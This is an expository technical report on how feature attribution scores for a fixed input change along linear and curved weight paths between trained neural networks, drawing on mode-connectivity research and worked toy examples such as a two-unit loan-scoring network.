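# How feature attributions change along paths between trained neural networks

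## Attributions, trained networks and the paths between them

A feature attribution assigns each part of a neural network's input a score for how much it contributed to a given output. For a network that judges loan applications, income might get a large positive score and debt a large negative one. People use these scores to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a medical classifier that picks up artefacts in tissue images unrelated to the disease. The scores apply to a single trained network. Retraining the network from a different random seed usually produces different weights with about the same accuracy, and the attributions may differ too.

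Both sets of weights are points in the same high-dimensional space, so a line or curve can connect them. The network can run with the weights at any point on this line or curve, which is called a weight path. The attributions for one fixed input, computed by one fixed method at each point of a weight path, form an attribution path. Whether attribution paths are smooth, erratic or nearly flat affects how much anyone should trust a single explanation. Few studies have measured attribution paths directly. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics or from comparing separately trained networks, which are only the ends of a path.

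### Networks, losses and logits

A network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the set of all weights. A classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the predictions fit the data. For classifiers, it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. Training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the loss in many small steps, each based on a random batch of examples. A trained solution is a setting of all the weights with low loss, reached by training. It is also called a mode or a minimum in the literature on weight paths.

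Training changes θ. An attribution method holds θ fixed and asks about x, and it needs a single number to explain, often the logit of one class. A toy loan network is enough to show how the common methods work. Let i be the applicant's income and d the debt, both in units of 10,000 dollars, and let the score for approval be

f = 2·max(0, i − d) − max(0, d − 2).

The network has two hidden units. One responds to income in excess of debt, the other to debt above 20,000 dollars. A positive score means approval. An applicant with an income of 50,000 dollars and a debt of 30,000 dollars gets a score of 2·2 − 1 = 3.

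### Scoring one loan application

The input gradient, also called saliency, is the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, ∂f/∂xⱼ. For this applicant it is 2 for income and −3 for debt, so another 10,000 dollars of debt would lower the output by three points.

In deep networks this derivative is noisy. When Samek and colleagues fed the image classifier VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster from frame to frame than the output itself. To reduce this noise, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with Gaussian noise ε added, E[∇f(x + ε)]. With noise of 10,000 dollars on both features, one of the hidden units is off for some of the copies, and the scores shrink to 1.84 and −2.68.

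Integrated gradients starts from a reference input x₀, here an applicant with no income and no debt, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real applicant:

Rⱼ = (xⱼ − x₀ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + s(x − x₀))/∂xⱼ ds.

The attributions are 10 for income and −7 for debt. They add up to 3, the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score of 0. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the score being explained and the reference score.

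Other methods, known as removal-based attribution, remove features and measure how the output changes. Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, and records the drop in the output. Setting income to zero lowers the score from 3 to −1, so income's attribution is 4. Setting debt to zero raises the score from 3 to 10, so debt's attribution is −7. The sum of these attributions has no particular meaning, because each removal ignores the other feature's effect.

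Shapley values come from game theory, and they fix this by averaging a feature's effect over every order in which the features could arrive:

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features without j, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S keep their real values. If income is added first, the score goes from 0 to 10, and if it is added second, from −1 to 3. Income's average effect is therefore 7, and debt's is −4. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so in practice people approximate these values. DeepSHAP approximates them for deep networks by passing differences from a reference input back through the layers, one simple component at a time, and averaging over several references. With the single zero reference, it gives 10 and −7 here, compared with the exact values of 7 and −4.

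| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2 | −3 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.84 | −2.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | −7 |
| Occlusion | 4 | −7 |
| Shapley values | 7 | −4 |
| DeepSHAP | 10 | −7 |

The methods give the same signs but differ in which feature they rank higher, even for one network and one applicant. Any comparison between networks therefore has to keep the method and the reference input fixed.

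Grad-CAM has no row because it applies to convolutional networks, which process images. Suppose the bank's network also takes a scan of the applicant's payslip as input. The network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse maps Aᵏ, each showing where on the page some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by αₖ, the average derivative of the output with respect to that map's entries, and displays max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ), enlarged to the size of the scan. The result highlights regions rather than scoring individual pixels.

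### Why a second training run ends at different weights

The random seed determines the starting weights, the order of the training examples and any random changes to them, such as cropping an image. It has little effect on final accuracy. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained VGG-16 from three initialisations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and got 93.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. But the particular errors vary. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) compared image classifiers from different initialisations and found that the sets of misclassified test images overlapped by at most 70%.

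*The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why so many solutions exist. First, modern networks have far more weights than they need, so they can represent functions that behave alike on the training data but very differently elsewhere. Second, many different weight settings can produce the same function. In the loan network, for example, if we list the debt unit first and the income-minus-debt unit second, and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the weight vector changes but f and every score in the table above stay the same.

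If P is a matrix that reorders the units of a hidden layer, replacing the incoming weights W₁ with PW₁, the biases b₁ with Pb₁ and the outgoing weights W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the network's function unchanged. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)ᴸ equivalent orderings. For one layer of ten units, that is more than 3.5 million. Networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, ·), also have a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged.

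Two separately trained networks therefore differ in what they compute and in how their units happen to be numbered. Only the difference in what they compute can show up in the attributions at the ends of a path, but both differences affect the attributions in between.

### Straight lines, curves and barriers

The straight path between solutions θ₁ and θ₂ is

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1.

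If θ₁ is the loan network and θ₂ is its reordered copy, then halfway between them both hidden units have the averaged incoming weights and the averaged outgoing weight. The score there is max(0, 0.5i − 1), which doesn't depend on debt. An applicant with an income of 50,000 dollars and a debt of 60,000 scores −4 at both ends and 1.5 at the midpoint, so a refusal becomes an approval. The input gradient for the first applicant changes from (2, −3) at θ₁ to (0.5, 0) at the midpoint, then returns to (2, −3) at θ₂. This toy example isn't evidence about real networks, but it proves that identical attributions at the two ends don't guarantee the same attributions between them.

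The loss barrier puts a number on how bad the middle gets. It is the largest rise of the loss on the path above the straight interpolation of the losses at its ends:

B = max over t of [ L(θ(t)) − (1 − t)L(θ₁) − tL(θ₂) ].

Definitions of the barrier vary a little. Frankle and colleagues use classification error and subtract the mean error of the two ends, while Song and Zheng subtract the loss of the worse end, which gives smaller barriers. If the losses at the ends are 0.2 and 0.4 and the peak along the path is 0.5, the barrier is 0.2 by the formula above and 0.1 by Song and Zheng's. Two solutions are mode connected if some path between them, often a curved one, keeps the loss low throughout. They are linearly mode connected if the straight path does.

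The most common curved path is the quadratic Bezier curve, which Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, introduced for this purpose:

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂.

The ends stay fixed, and the curve bends towards the middle point θ₁₂, which is a full set of weights. The algorithm trains θ₁₂ as it would an ordinary network, except that each iteration first draws a random t between 0 and 1 and computes the weights θ(t). It then measures the loss at θ(t) on a batch of data and adjusts θ₁₂ slightly to lower it. Repeating this minimises the average loss over t. A pass over the data usually takes less than 50% longer than in normal training. An even simpler choice is a polygonal chain, two straight segments that meet at a trained bend.

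Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales activations by means and variances stored during training. Points between the ends of the curve have no stored values, so Garipov and colleagues compute them with an extra pass over the data. Without this step, attributions on the curve would describe a malfunctioning network. A pair of networks also has many low-loss paths, and in principle as many attribution paths. When Garipov and colleagues trained two polygonal chains between the same two VGG-16 networks, the bends ended up 29.6 apart in weight space, while the networks themselves were 50 apart.

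In this field, "path" can also mean a path between inputs, along which the network's weights stay fixed. Integrated gradients follows such a path from a reference input to the real input. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) connects one image to another through intermediate images on which a trained network's loss is low.

### What researchers have managed to connect

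In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues independently found paths between separately trained networks that avoid the high loss on the straight line between them. Until then, because of that high loss, researchers usually pictured each trained solution at the bottom of its own valley. The table gives test errors from Garipov and colleagues, in per cent, at the worst point on each path.

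| Network and data | Worse end | Straight line | Bezier curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 |

Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%. The network performs about as well everywhere along the curve as it does at the ends.

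Draxler and colleagues used a method from molecular physics that treats the path as a chain of points and moves each one downhill, at right angles to the chain. For deep networks, the test error rose along the path by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. The paths are flat only relative to the loss of an untrained network, which starts at 2.3. For one network, the training loss rose from 0.0008 to 0.0046, almost sixfold.

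Their explanation is spare capacity. In their example, a two-unit network for a textbook problem, the units cannot swap places without causing an error along the way, but they can if a third unit is available. The same method works for the loan network if it has a third hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero. This spare unit first copies the debt unit's incoming weights, which has no effect yet, and then gradually takes over its outgoing weight. The debt unit no longer affects the output, so it can become a copy of the income-minus-debt unit, and so on until the two original units have swapped places. The function and all attributions stay the same along this path.

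The ends of a real curve, however, compute different functions. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a curve with those of a second network further along it. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the error of the averaged predictions began to fall when the second network was at t ≈ 0.1, and from t ≈ 0.4 it was as low as when they averaged the two ends. Averaging helps only if the networks make different errors, so predictions change along the curve even while accuracy stays steady. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), Benton, Maddox and colleagues later showed that the curves lie within multi-dimensional regions of low loss.

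To study straight paths between networks, Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders. If the copies separated at the very start, the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network. If they shared the first 3% of training (ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10) or the first 20% (ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection), they ended up linearly connected. The same effect probably explains why language models fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to be linearly connected. According to Song and Zheng, much of the practice of merging models relies on this.

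Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most of the barrier between independently trained networks comes from the arbitrary numbering of hidden units, and that permutation alignment (reordering one network's units to match the other's) would remove it. *Git Re-Basin* then reported the first zero-barrier line between two independently trained ResNets. This worked for very wide networks, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reported that with enough width, a merged network can match the originals without any reordering.

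In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) have since found that networks on the line between two aligned networks can be more accurate than those at its ends. In ResNet-20 networks sixteen times the usual width, moving one network's weights a tenth of the way toward the other's raised test accuracy by 0.18 points on average. Steps of comparable size in random directions did not raise accuracy.

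*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) extended alignment to transformers, the architecture behind language models, which have further symmetries such as rotations of their internal representations. It reported the first low-barrier lines between independently trained transformers. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of alignment and measured barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 on straight lines between small GPT-2 models. A rise of 0.4 in this loss means that the correct next token gets about a third less probability on (geometric) average. Adding one trained bend to the path cut the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06. For GPT-2, keeping the loss nearly constant therefore currently requires a bent path, even after alignment.

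Theory also does not guarantee a low-loss path in every case. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently wide two-layer networks trained with the same optimiser lie in a connected set of solutions. They also construct a network with two hidden units in which no zero-loss path connects the solutions favoured by two common optimisers, AdamW and Muon. For straight lines, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows that rescaling symmetry can make the barrier arbitrarily large, and that under some further assumptions reordering the hidden units does not help. SGD seems to reach only a small part of all solutions, which may be why barriers in experiments are lower than in this worst case.

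*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, August 2026), the newest extension, connects two independently trained copies of a diffusion model, which generates images of flowers by removing noise. It does the same for two copies of NanoCLIP, a contrastive model that matches photographs with captions. The algorithm moves a few layers at a time towards the target network, retrains until the loss is low again, and repeats. Moving all layers at once failed. Several layers stop slightly short of the target. The algorithm produces a sequence of saved networks and no formula describes the path, so an attribution path for these models would consist of scores computed at the saved networks.

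## What it means for attributions to be stable along a path

Let a(x; θ) be the list of scores that a fixed method gives for an input x when the weights are θ, with the class to explain and the reference input also fixed. Along a weight path θ(t), the attribution path is

A(t) = a(x; θ(t)), for t from 0 to 1.

With n features, A(t) is a point in n-dimensional space that moves as t increases. It may move steadily from its starting point to its endpoint, move far away and return, or stay still and then jump. A single number can't distinguish these cases, and the literature has no settled terms for them. The four measures below are this report's own working definitions.

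### Gap, length, departure and jumps

The endpoint gap is the distance between the attributions of the two trained networks, ‖A(1) − A(0)‖. It does not depend on the networks in between.

The length is the total distance that A(t) travels. To estimate it, choose grid points 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < tₘ = 1 and add up the steps:

Σₖ ‖A(tₖ) − A(tₖ₋₁)‖.

Adding grid points never decreases this sum, and the length is its limit as the grid becomes finer. For a smooth path, the length equals ∫₀¹ ‖A′(t)‖ dt.

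The largest departure has the same form as the loss barrier. It compares the attributions at t with a straight interpolation of those at the ends:

max over t of ‖A(t) − [(1 − t)A(0) + tA(1)]‖.

The departure depends on how quickly t moves along each part of the weight path, unlike the gap and the length. Two studies that parametrise the same curve differently can therefore get different departures.

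A jump is an abrupt change in the attributions at some value of t. Its size is the distance between the attributions just before and just after that value.

The triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, links the first two measures:

‖A(1) − A(0)‖ = ‖Σₖ [A(tₖ) − A(tₖ₋₁)]‖ ≤ Σₖ ‖A(tₖ) − A(tₖ₋₁)‖ ≤ length.

The equality holds because all the intermediate terms cancel. So the length is at least the endpoint gap, and the two are equal only if A(t) moves in a straight line without turning back. If two separately trained networks give very different attributions, the attributions must therefore move at least that far on every path between them, straight or curved. But even if the two networks agree, the attributions in between can still move, as they did between the loan network and its reordered copy.

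### Two swapped hidden units

An even simpler pair of networks lets us calculate how much attributions can move along a path when the gap is zero. Suppose the first network computes relu(x₁) + 3relu(x₂), where relu(z) = max(0, z), and the second is the same network with its two hidden units swapped.

On the straight path between them, the first unit receives (1 − t)x₁ + tx₂ and has an outgoing weight of 1 + 2t. The second receives tx₁ + (1 − t)x₂ and has an outgoing weight of 3 − 2t. If both inputs are positive, both units stay on, and the input gradient is

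A(t) = (1 + 4t − 4t², 3 − 4t + 4t²).

A(t) is (1, 3) at both ends and (2, 2) in the middle. The two scores add up to 4 throughout, so A(t) moves in a straight line from (1, 3) to (2, 2), a distance of √2, and back. The endpoint gap is 0, the length is 2√2 ≈ 2.83, the largest departure is √2 ≈ 1.41, and there are no jumps. The output for the input (1, 1) is 4 at every t, so the movement can't be detected from that output.

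For some other inputs, the gradient jumps because ReLU units switch on or off along the path. For the input (1, −2), the gradient drops from about (1.11, 0.56) to (0, 0) at t = 1/3 and returns at t = 2/3. Each jump has size 1.24, and the endpoint gap is still 0.

All of this movement comes from the numbering of the units, so permutation alignment removes it. Alignment methods typically find the right order by solving an assignment problem, as *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes. Here, reordering the units turns the second network back into the first, so the weight path shrinks to a point and all four measures become zero. For separately trained networks, alignment cannot bring the length below the endpoint gap, because it leaves the attributions at both ends unchanged.

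### Comparing two sets of scores

Euclidean distance depends on the scale of the scores. If the weights and biases of a classifier's last layer double, every logit and every input gradient doubles, but the predicted class stays the same. Cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), removes the scale and compares only directions. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) focuses on direction because people usually normalise attribution maps before they display them. However, 1 − cosine similarity is unsuitable for measuring path length because, unlike the angle itself, it violates the triangle inequality. Two 45° turns in the same direction count as 0.29 each, or 0.59 in total before rounding, while the full 90° turn counts as 1.

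Many users pay little attention to exact attribution values. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, 19 cared about the signs, and 18 looked carefully at the order of the top features.

Rank correlation compares the order of all features. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes Kendall's version as the proportion of feature pairs that keep their order. Top-k overlap takes the k highest-ranked features from each list and divides the number in common by k. The Jaccard version divides instead by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. If two of the top three features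 match, the overlap is 2/3 and the Jaccard score is 1/2. Some studies rank features by absolute value and others by signed value, which can give different results.

In an image, it also matters where the scores are. Structural similarity compares two maps window by window:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)].

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two maps within a window, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, σ₁₂ is their covariance, and the small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the denominator away from zero. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) scales each map to run from 0 to 1, then uses windows of 11 by 11 pixels.

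Top-k overlap counts only pixels in exactly the same position, so a highlight that shifts by one pixel can count as lost. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) compared attributions before and after small changes designed to disturb them. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two collections of small greyscale images, the overlap of the top 100 pixels was near 40%. It rose above 90% when top pixels directly next to each other in the two maps also counted as matches.

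Three more scores take signs into account. Sign agreement, which Krishna and colleagues introduced, is the fraction of top-k features that appear in both lists with the same sign. Signed-set agreement is 1 if the two top-k sets contain the same features with the same signs, in any order, and 0 otherwise. Consistent direction of contribution is 1 if every top-k feature of either list has the same sign in the other list, and 0 otherwise. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses all three. It adapts the last two from *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022), which counts disagreements instead. Both papers use the abbreviation CDC, but a value of 1 means "consistent" in the 2023 paper and "contradicting" in the 2022 paper.

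The result also depends on k. In an example from Brunet and colleagues, one model gives four features the scores (0.4, 0.7, −0.9, −0.1) and another gives them (−0.5, 0.8, −0.7, 0.3). The top-1 sets differ, but the top-2 sets are the same. The top-3 sets also contain the same features, but the first feature's score has a different sign in each model. For k = 3, sign agreement is therefore 2/3 and the other two measures are 0.

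A top-k score can change sharply while the attributions barely change. Suppose two features have attributions of 0.501 and 0.499 at one point on a path, and 0.499 and 0.501 at the next. The top feature changes, although each attribution moves by only 0.002. The table compares this near tie with the first 40% of the path between the swapped networks, where the gradient moves from (1, 3) to (1.96, 2.04) and the second feature has the larger value at both ends.

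| Measure | Near tie | Swapped units, t = 0 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.003 | 1.36 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| Spearman correlation | −1 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Top-1 sign agreement | 0 | 1 |
| Top-1 signed-set agreement | 0 | 1 |
| Top-1 consistent direction | 1 | 1 |

In the near tie, changing each attribution score by 0.002 reduces the top-1 overlap from perfect to zero. In the swapped networks, the second feature loses almost all of its lead but stays ahead, so every rank-based measure remains perfect.

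In real data too, attribution scores can change little while the top-ranked features change. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeatedly computed approximate Shapley values for the same borrowers in a credit dataset and compared the differences between runs with a randomised baseline. Almost no pair of runs differed by more than the baseline in Euclidean distance, but 10 to 65% of pairs did when measured by the Jaccard score for the top three features, depending on the model and the sampling method. They attribute this to features with similar scores, because small changes can reverse their order.

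A sudden drop in a top-k score along a path therefore does not prove that the attributions jumped. The drop may still matter to someone who sees only the top three reasons for a decision.

### Other kinds of stability

Researchers also use "stability" and "robustness" for several other properties. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) notes that usage is inconsistent, and reserves "robustness" for cases where the model stays fixed and "stability" for cases where it changes.

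| Property | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stability along a weight path | Weights, step by step | Input, method, random draws |
| Robustness to input changes | Input, slightly | Network, method |
| Agreement between methods | Method | Network, input |
| Low sampling noise | The method's random draws | Network, input, method |
| Agreement between retrained networks | Network, all at once | Input, method |

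Of these, robustness to input changes has been studied the longest. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for tiny changes to an image that would change its attributions as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They found pairs of images that look the same to a person and get the same label but have very different attributions. A common measure of this sensitivity is the largest value of ‖a(x + δ) − a(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ over small changes δ. Another is max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the attributions without dividing by ‖δ‖. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) approximates max-sensitivity with 50 perturbed copies of each image.

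Methods can disagree much more than they do in the loan example. For an image classifier, Krishna and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.001 between the pixel scores of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 24 said that raw values from different methods are not directly comparable. This objection does not apply to an attribution path, because one method produces all of its points.

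Sampling noise affects methods that rely on random draws. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, one run of the explanation software on a rejected loan application highlighted the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run on the same trained model and application highlighted savings, checking account status and credit history.

For disagreement between retrained networks, Brunet and colleagues introduced the term "explanatory multiplicity".

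Attributions can change along the path even when all four of these other properties hold perfectly. The swapped networks are an example at the input (1, 1). The gradient is constant near this input, so small input changes don't affect it. At both ends, the input gradient is (1, 3), and so are integrated gradients, occlusion and exact Shapley values computed with a zero reference. None of these calculations involves random draws, and the two end networks agree completely. The attribution path still has length 2√2.

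### Measuring an attribution path

The first step is to fix the inputs, the method, the reference input and the class to explain for every t. If the method instead used the logit of whichever class had the highest probability at each t, the attributions could change just because that class had changed. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, who study input changes, compare attributions only when the predicted class stays the same. Without this filter, up to 99% of their comparisons would have been between explanations of different predictions. On a weight path, the equivalent is to record the predicted class at each t and report separately on the inputs for which it changes.

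The experimenter next chooses a grid of t values that includes both ends. At each grid point, they set the weights to θ(t), recompute any batch-normalisation statistics, and save the loss, the accuracy, the outputs and the raw attributions. The sum of the steps is a lower bound on the length, and it can be far too low if the grid is coarse. For the swapped networks, a grid with only the two ends gives a length of 0, and one that divides the path into thirds gives 2.51 instead of 2.83. Halving the spacing shows whether the estimate has settled. It also helps identify jumps, because steps on a smooth stretch shrink as the grid becomes finer, while a step across a jump does not.

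Attribution methods that use random draws need the same draws at every t, because fresh draws would add noise to every step. If the noise alone put neighbouring attributions 0.01 apart, a path of 100 steps along which the true attributions never changed would appear to have a length of 1, and a finer grid would make the error worse. Brunet and colleagues reuse the same samples for every model, so that two models with identical outputs everywhere get identical explanations. Setting a seed may not be enough, since Hwang and colleagues found that one of the seeds in Kernel SHAP, an estimator of Shapley values, had no effect in their setting. Running the method twice at the same t reveals such problems and shows how large a step must be to count as real movement.

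Computing time limits the choice of attribution method. In one reported configuration, Kernel SHAP took about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases. At that rate, a path with 21 grid points would take about three weeks. Input gradients are much faster to compute, since each one needs only one backward pass through the network.

Every plot of attributions along a path should also show the loss. Large changes in attributions at the top of a high loss barrier occur in a network that no longer works and whose explanations nobody would use. Small changes can also mislead. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* warns that a model's attributions may become most robust only after its accuracy has fallen to chance. If a network's output no longer depends on its input, the gradient with respect to the input is zero everywhere and therefore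 does not change.

Finally, the four measures should be calculated for both raw and normalised scores. Ghorbani and colleagues divide the absolute scores by their sum, so that only relative importance counts. Dividing the raw scores by their Euclidean norm instead keeps the signs. If the raw scores change but the normalised ones do not, the network has become more or less sensitive to all features in the same proportion. Normalisation fails when the scores are close to zero, because tiny changes can then change their direction completely. For the input (1, −2) in the swapped networks, the gradient is zero between t = 1/3 and t = 2/3, so it has no direction and only the raw scores can describe that part of the path.

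## How attributions change as weights change

Calculus shows how fast attributions change along a weight path and why they can jump at a point where the output hardly changes. The input gradient is the easiest method to start with because it is already a derivative.

### The speed of an input gradient

Along a weight path θ(t), the input gradient is A(t) = ∇ₓf(x; θ(t)). By the chain rule, its component for feature j changes at the rate

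Aⱼ′(t) = Σₖ (∂²f/∂xⱼ∂θₖ) · θₖ′(t).

The factor θₖ′(t) is the rate at which weight k changes along the path. The mixed derivative ∂²f/∂xⱼ∂θₖ measures how much the output's sensitivity to feature j changes when weight k changes. On a straight path, θ′(t) is the constant vector θ₂ − θ₁. On a quadratic Bezier curve, θ′(t) is 2(1 − t)(θ₁₂ − θ₁) + 2t(θ₂ − θ₁₂).

For the two swapped hidden units, the attributions are A(t) = (1 + 4t − 4t², 3 − 4t + 4t²), so they change at the rate (4 − 8t, 8t − 4). The magnitude of this rate is 5.66 at both ends of the path and zero at the midpoint, where the attributions reverse direction.

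The more familiar second derivatives, taken in the inputs alone or in the weights alone, don't determine the mixed derivative. Those in the inputs determine how the input gradient changes with the input, and those in the weights describe how the output curves as the weights change. In the model f = w·x, both are zero, but the input gradient is w, so it changes by the same amount as the weights.

As the weights change, the integrated gradients attribution for feature j changes at a rate equal to xⱼ − x₀ⱼ times the average rate of change of the gradient's jth component over the points between the reference and the input. The rate for occlusion is the difference between the rates of change of the outputs with and without the feature occluded, so computing it requires no mixed derivative with respect to inputs and weights.

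### Straight lines, polynomials and jumps

The simplest models are linear in their weights:

f(x; θ) = f₀(x) + Σₖ θₖgₖ(x), with fixed functions f₀ and gₖ.

The logit of a logistic regression has this form, and so does that of a deep network if training changes only the last layer. Along a straight weight path, the input gradient is exactly (1 − t)A(0) + tA(1), so its largest departure from a straight line is zero and the length of its path equals the gap between its endpoints. The same is true of SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with a fixed reference, because all are linear in the model's output. It is not true of Grad-CAM, which multiplies derivatives by activations and then sets negative values to zero.

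Linearising a network around a starting point θ₀ also gives a model of this form, f(x; θ₀) + ∇_θf(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀). This model approximates the real network closely only while the weights stay near θ₀. If A(t) is twice differentiable, its largest departure from the straight interpolation is at most one eighth of the maximum of ‖A″(t)‖. For the swapped units, A″ is (−8, 8), which has length 11.3. One eighth of that is 1.41, exactly the departure calculated earlier.

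A deep linear network multiplies the input by one weight matrix after another, f = W_L⋯W₂W₁x, without activation functions. On a straight path, every matrix is linear in t, so the input gradient is a polynomial in t of degree at most L. On a quadratic Bezier curve, the degree is at most 2L. Even with two layers and one feature, the gradient can change along a path between networks that compute the same function. If both weights in f = v·w·x go from 1 to −1 on a straight path, the network computes f = x at both ends, but the gradient is (1 − 2t)², which falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1.

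*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves a similar result for ReLU networks. As long as the same units stay active, the outputs of an L-layer network are polynomials of degree L in the weights, with no weight raised to a power above 1. On a straight path, the input gradient is therefore polynomial in t until a unit switches on or off, when it can jump. In a network with one hidden layer, a unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v changes the gradient by v·w when it switches. The output does not jump, because the unit's activation is zero at that point.

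For a fixed input, the value that enters a first-layer unit is linear in t on a straight path, so each first-layer unit switches at most once. On a Bezier curve, it switches at most twice. Units in deeper layers can switch more often.

In wide networks the jumps are small, but there are many of them. Suppose a hidden layer has n units with outgoing weights of about 1/√n and incoming weight vectors of length about 1, as under common random initialisations. The gradient then has a length of about 1, and each jump has a size of about 1/√n. About half of the units switch between two independent sets of such weights. Their jumps add on the order of √n to the length of the attribution path, although most of them cancel out in the net change. The path can therefore be far longer than the endpoint gap without any single large change. This estimate may not hold after training, since trained weights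 are not random.

Softplus replaces the ReLU's kink with a smooth bend:

softplus(z) = (1/β)·log(1 + exp(βz)).

Its slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1, mostly between z = −4/β and z = 4/β. A jump in the gradient becomes a continuous change that is steeper for larger β. Jumps are less of a concern in newer networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures. Four of the six main image classifiers in its experiments use GELU or SiLU, which are both smooth.

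### A jump that the output does not reveal

A network with one hidden unit is enough to compare the methods. Let

f = x₁ + relu(x₁ + (4t − 2)x₂),

so that a single weight moves from −2 to 2, and let the input be (1, 1). The value entering the unit is 4t − 1, so the unit is off until t = 1/4. Up to that point the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). Afterwards the output is 4t and the gradient is (2, 4t − 2).

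| t | Output | Input gradient | SmoothGrad, x₂ | Occlusion, x₂ | Shapley value, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | −0.37 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Just below 1/4 | 1 | (1, 0) | −0.50 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Just above 1/4 | 1 | (2, −1) | −0.50 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | (2, 2) | 1.99 | 2 | 2 |

At t = 1/4 the gradient jumps by 1.41 while the output stays at 1. Someone who reads the gradient as an explanation would conclude that x₂ is irrelevant at t = 0.2, counts against the output at t = 0.3 and counts in its favour at t = 0.6. The endpoint gap is 2.24, the length is 4.41 and the largest departure is 1.68.

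The occlusion score for x₂ is continuous in t. Replacing x₂ with zero gives an output of 2 at every t, so the score is −1 up to t = 1/4 and 4t − 2 after that. The two formulas agree at t = 1/4. Exact Shapley values with a zero reference are continuous too, because they are averages of differences between outputs.

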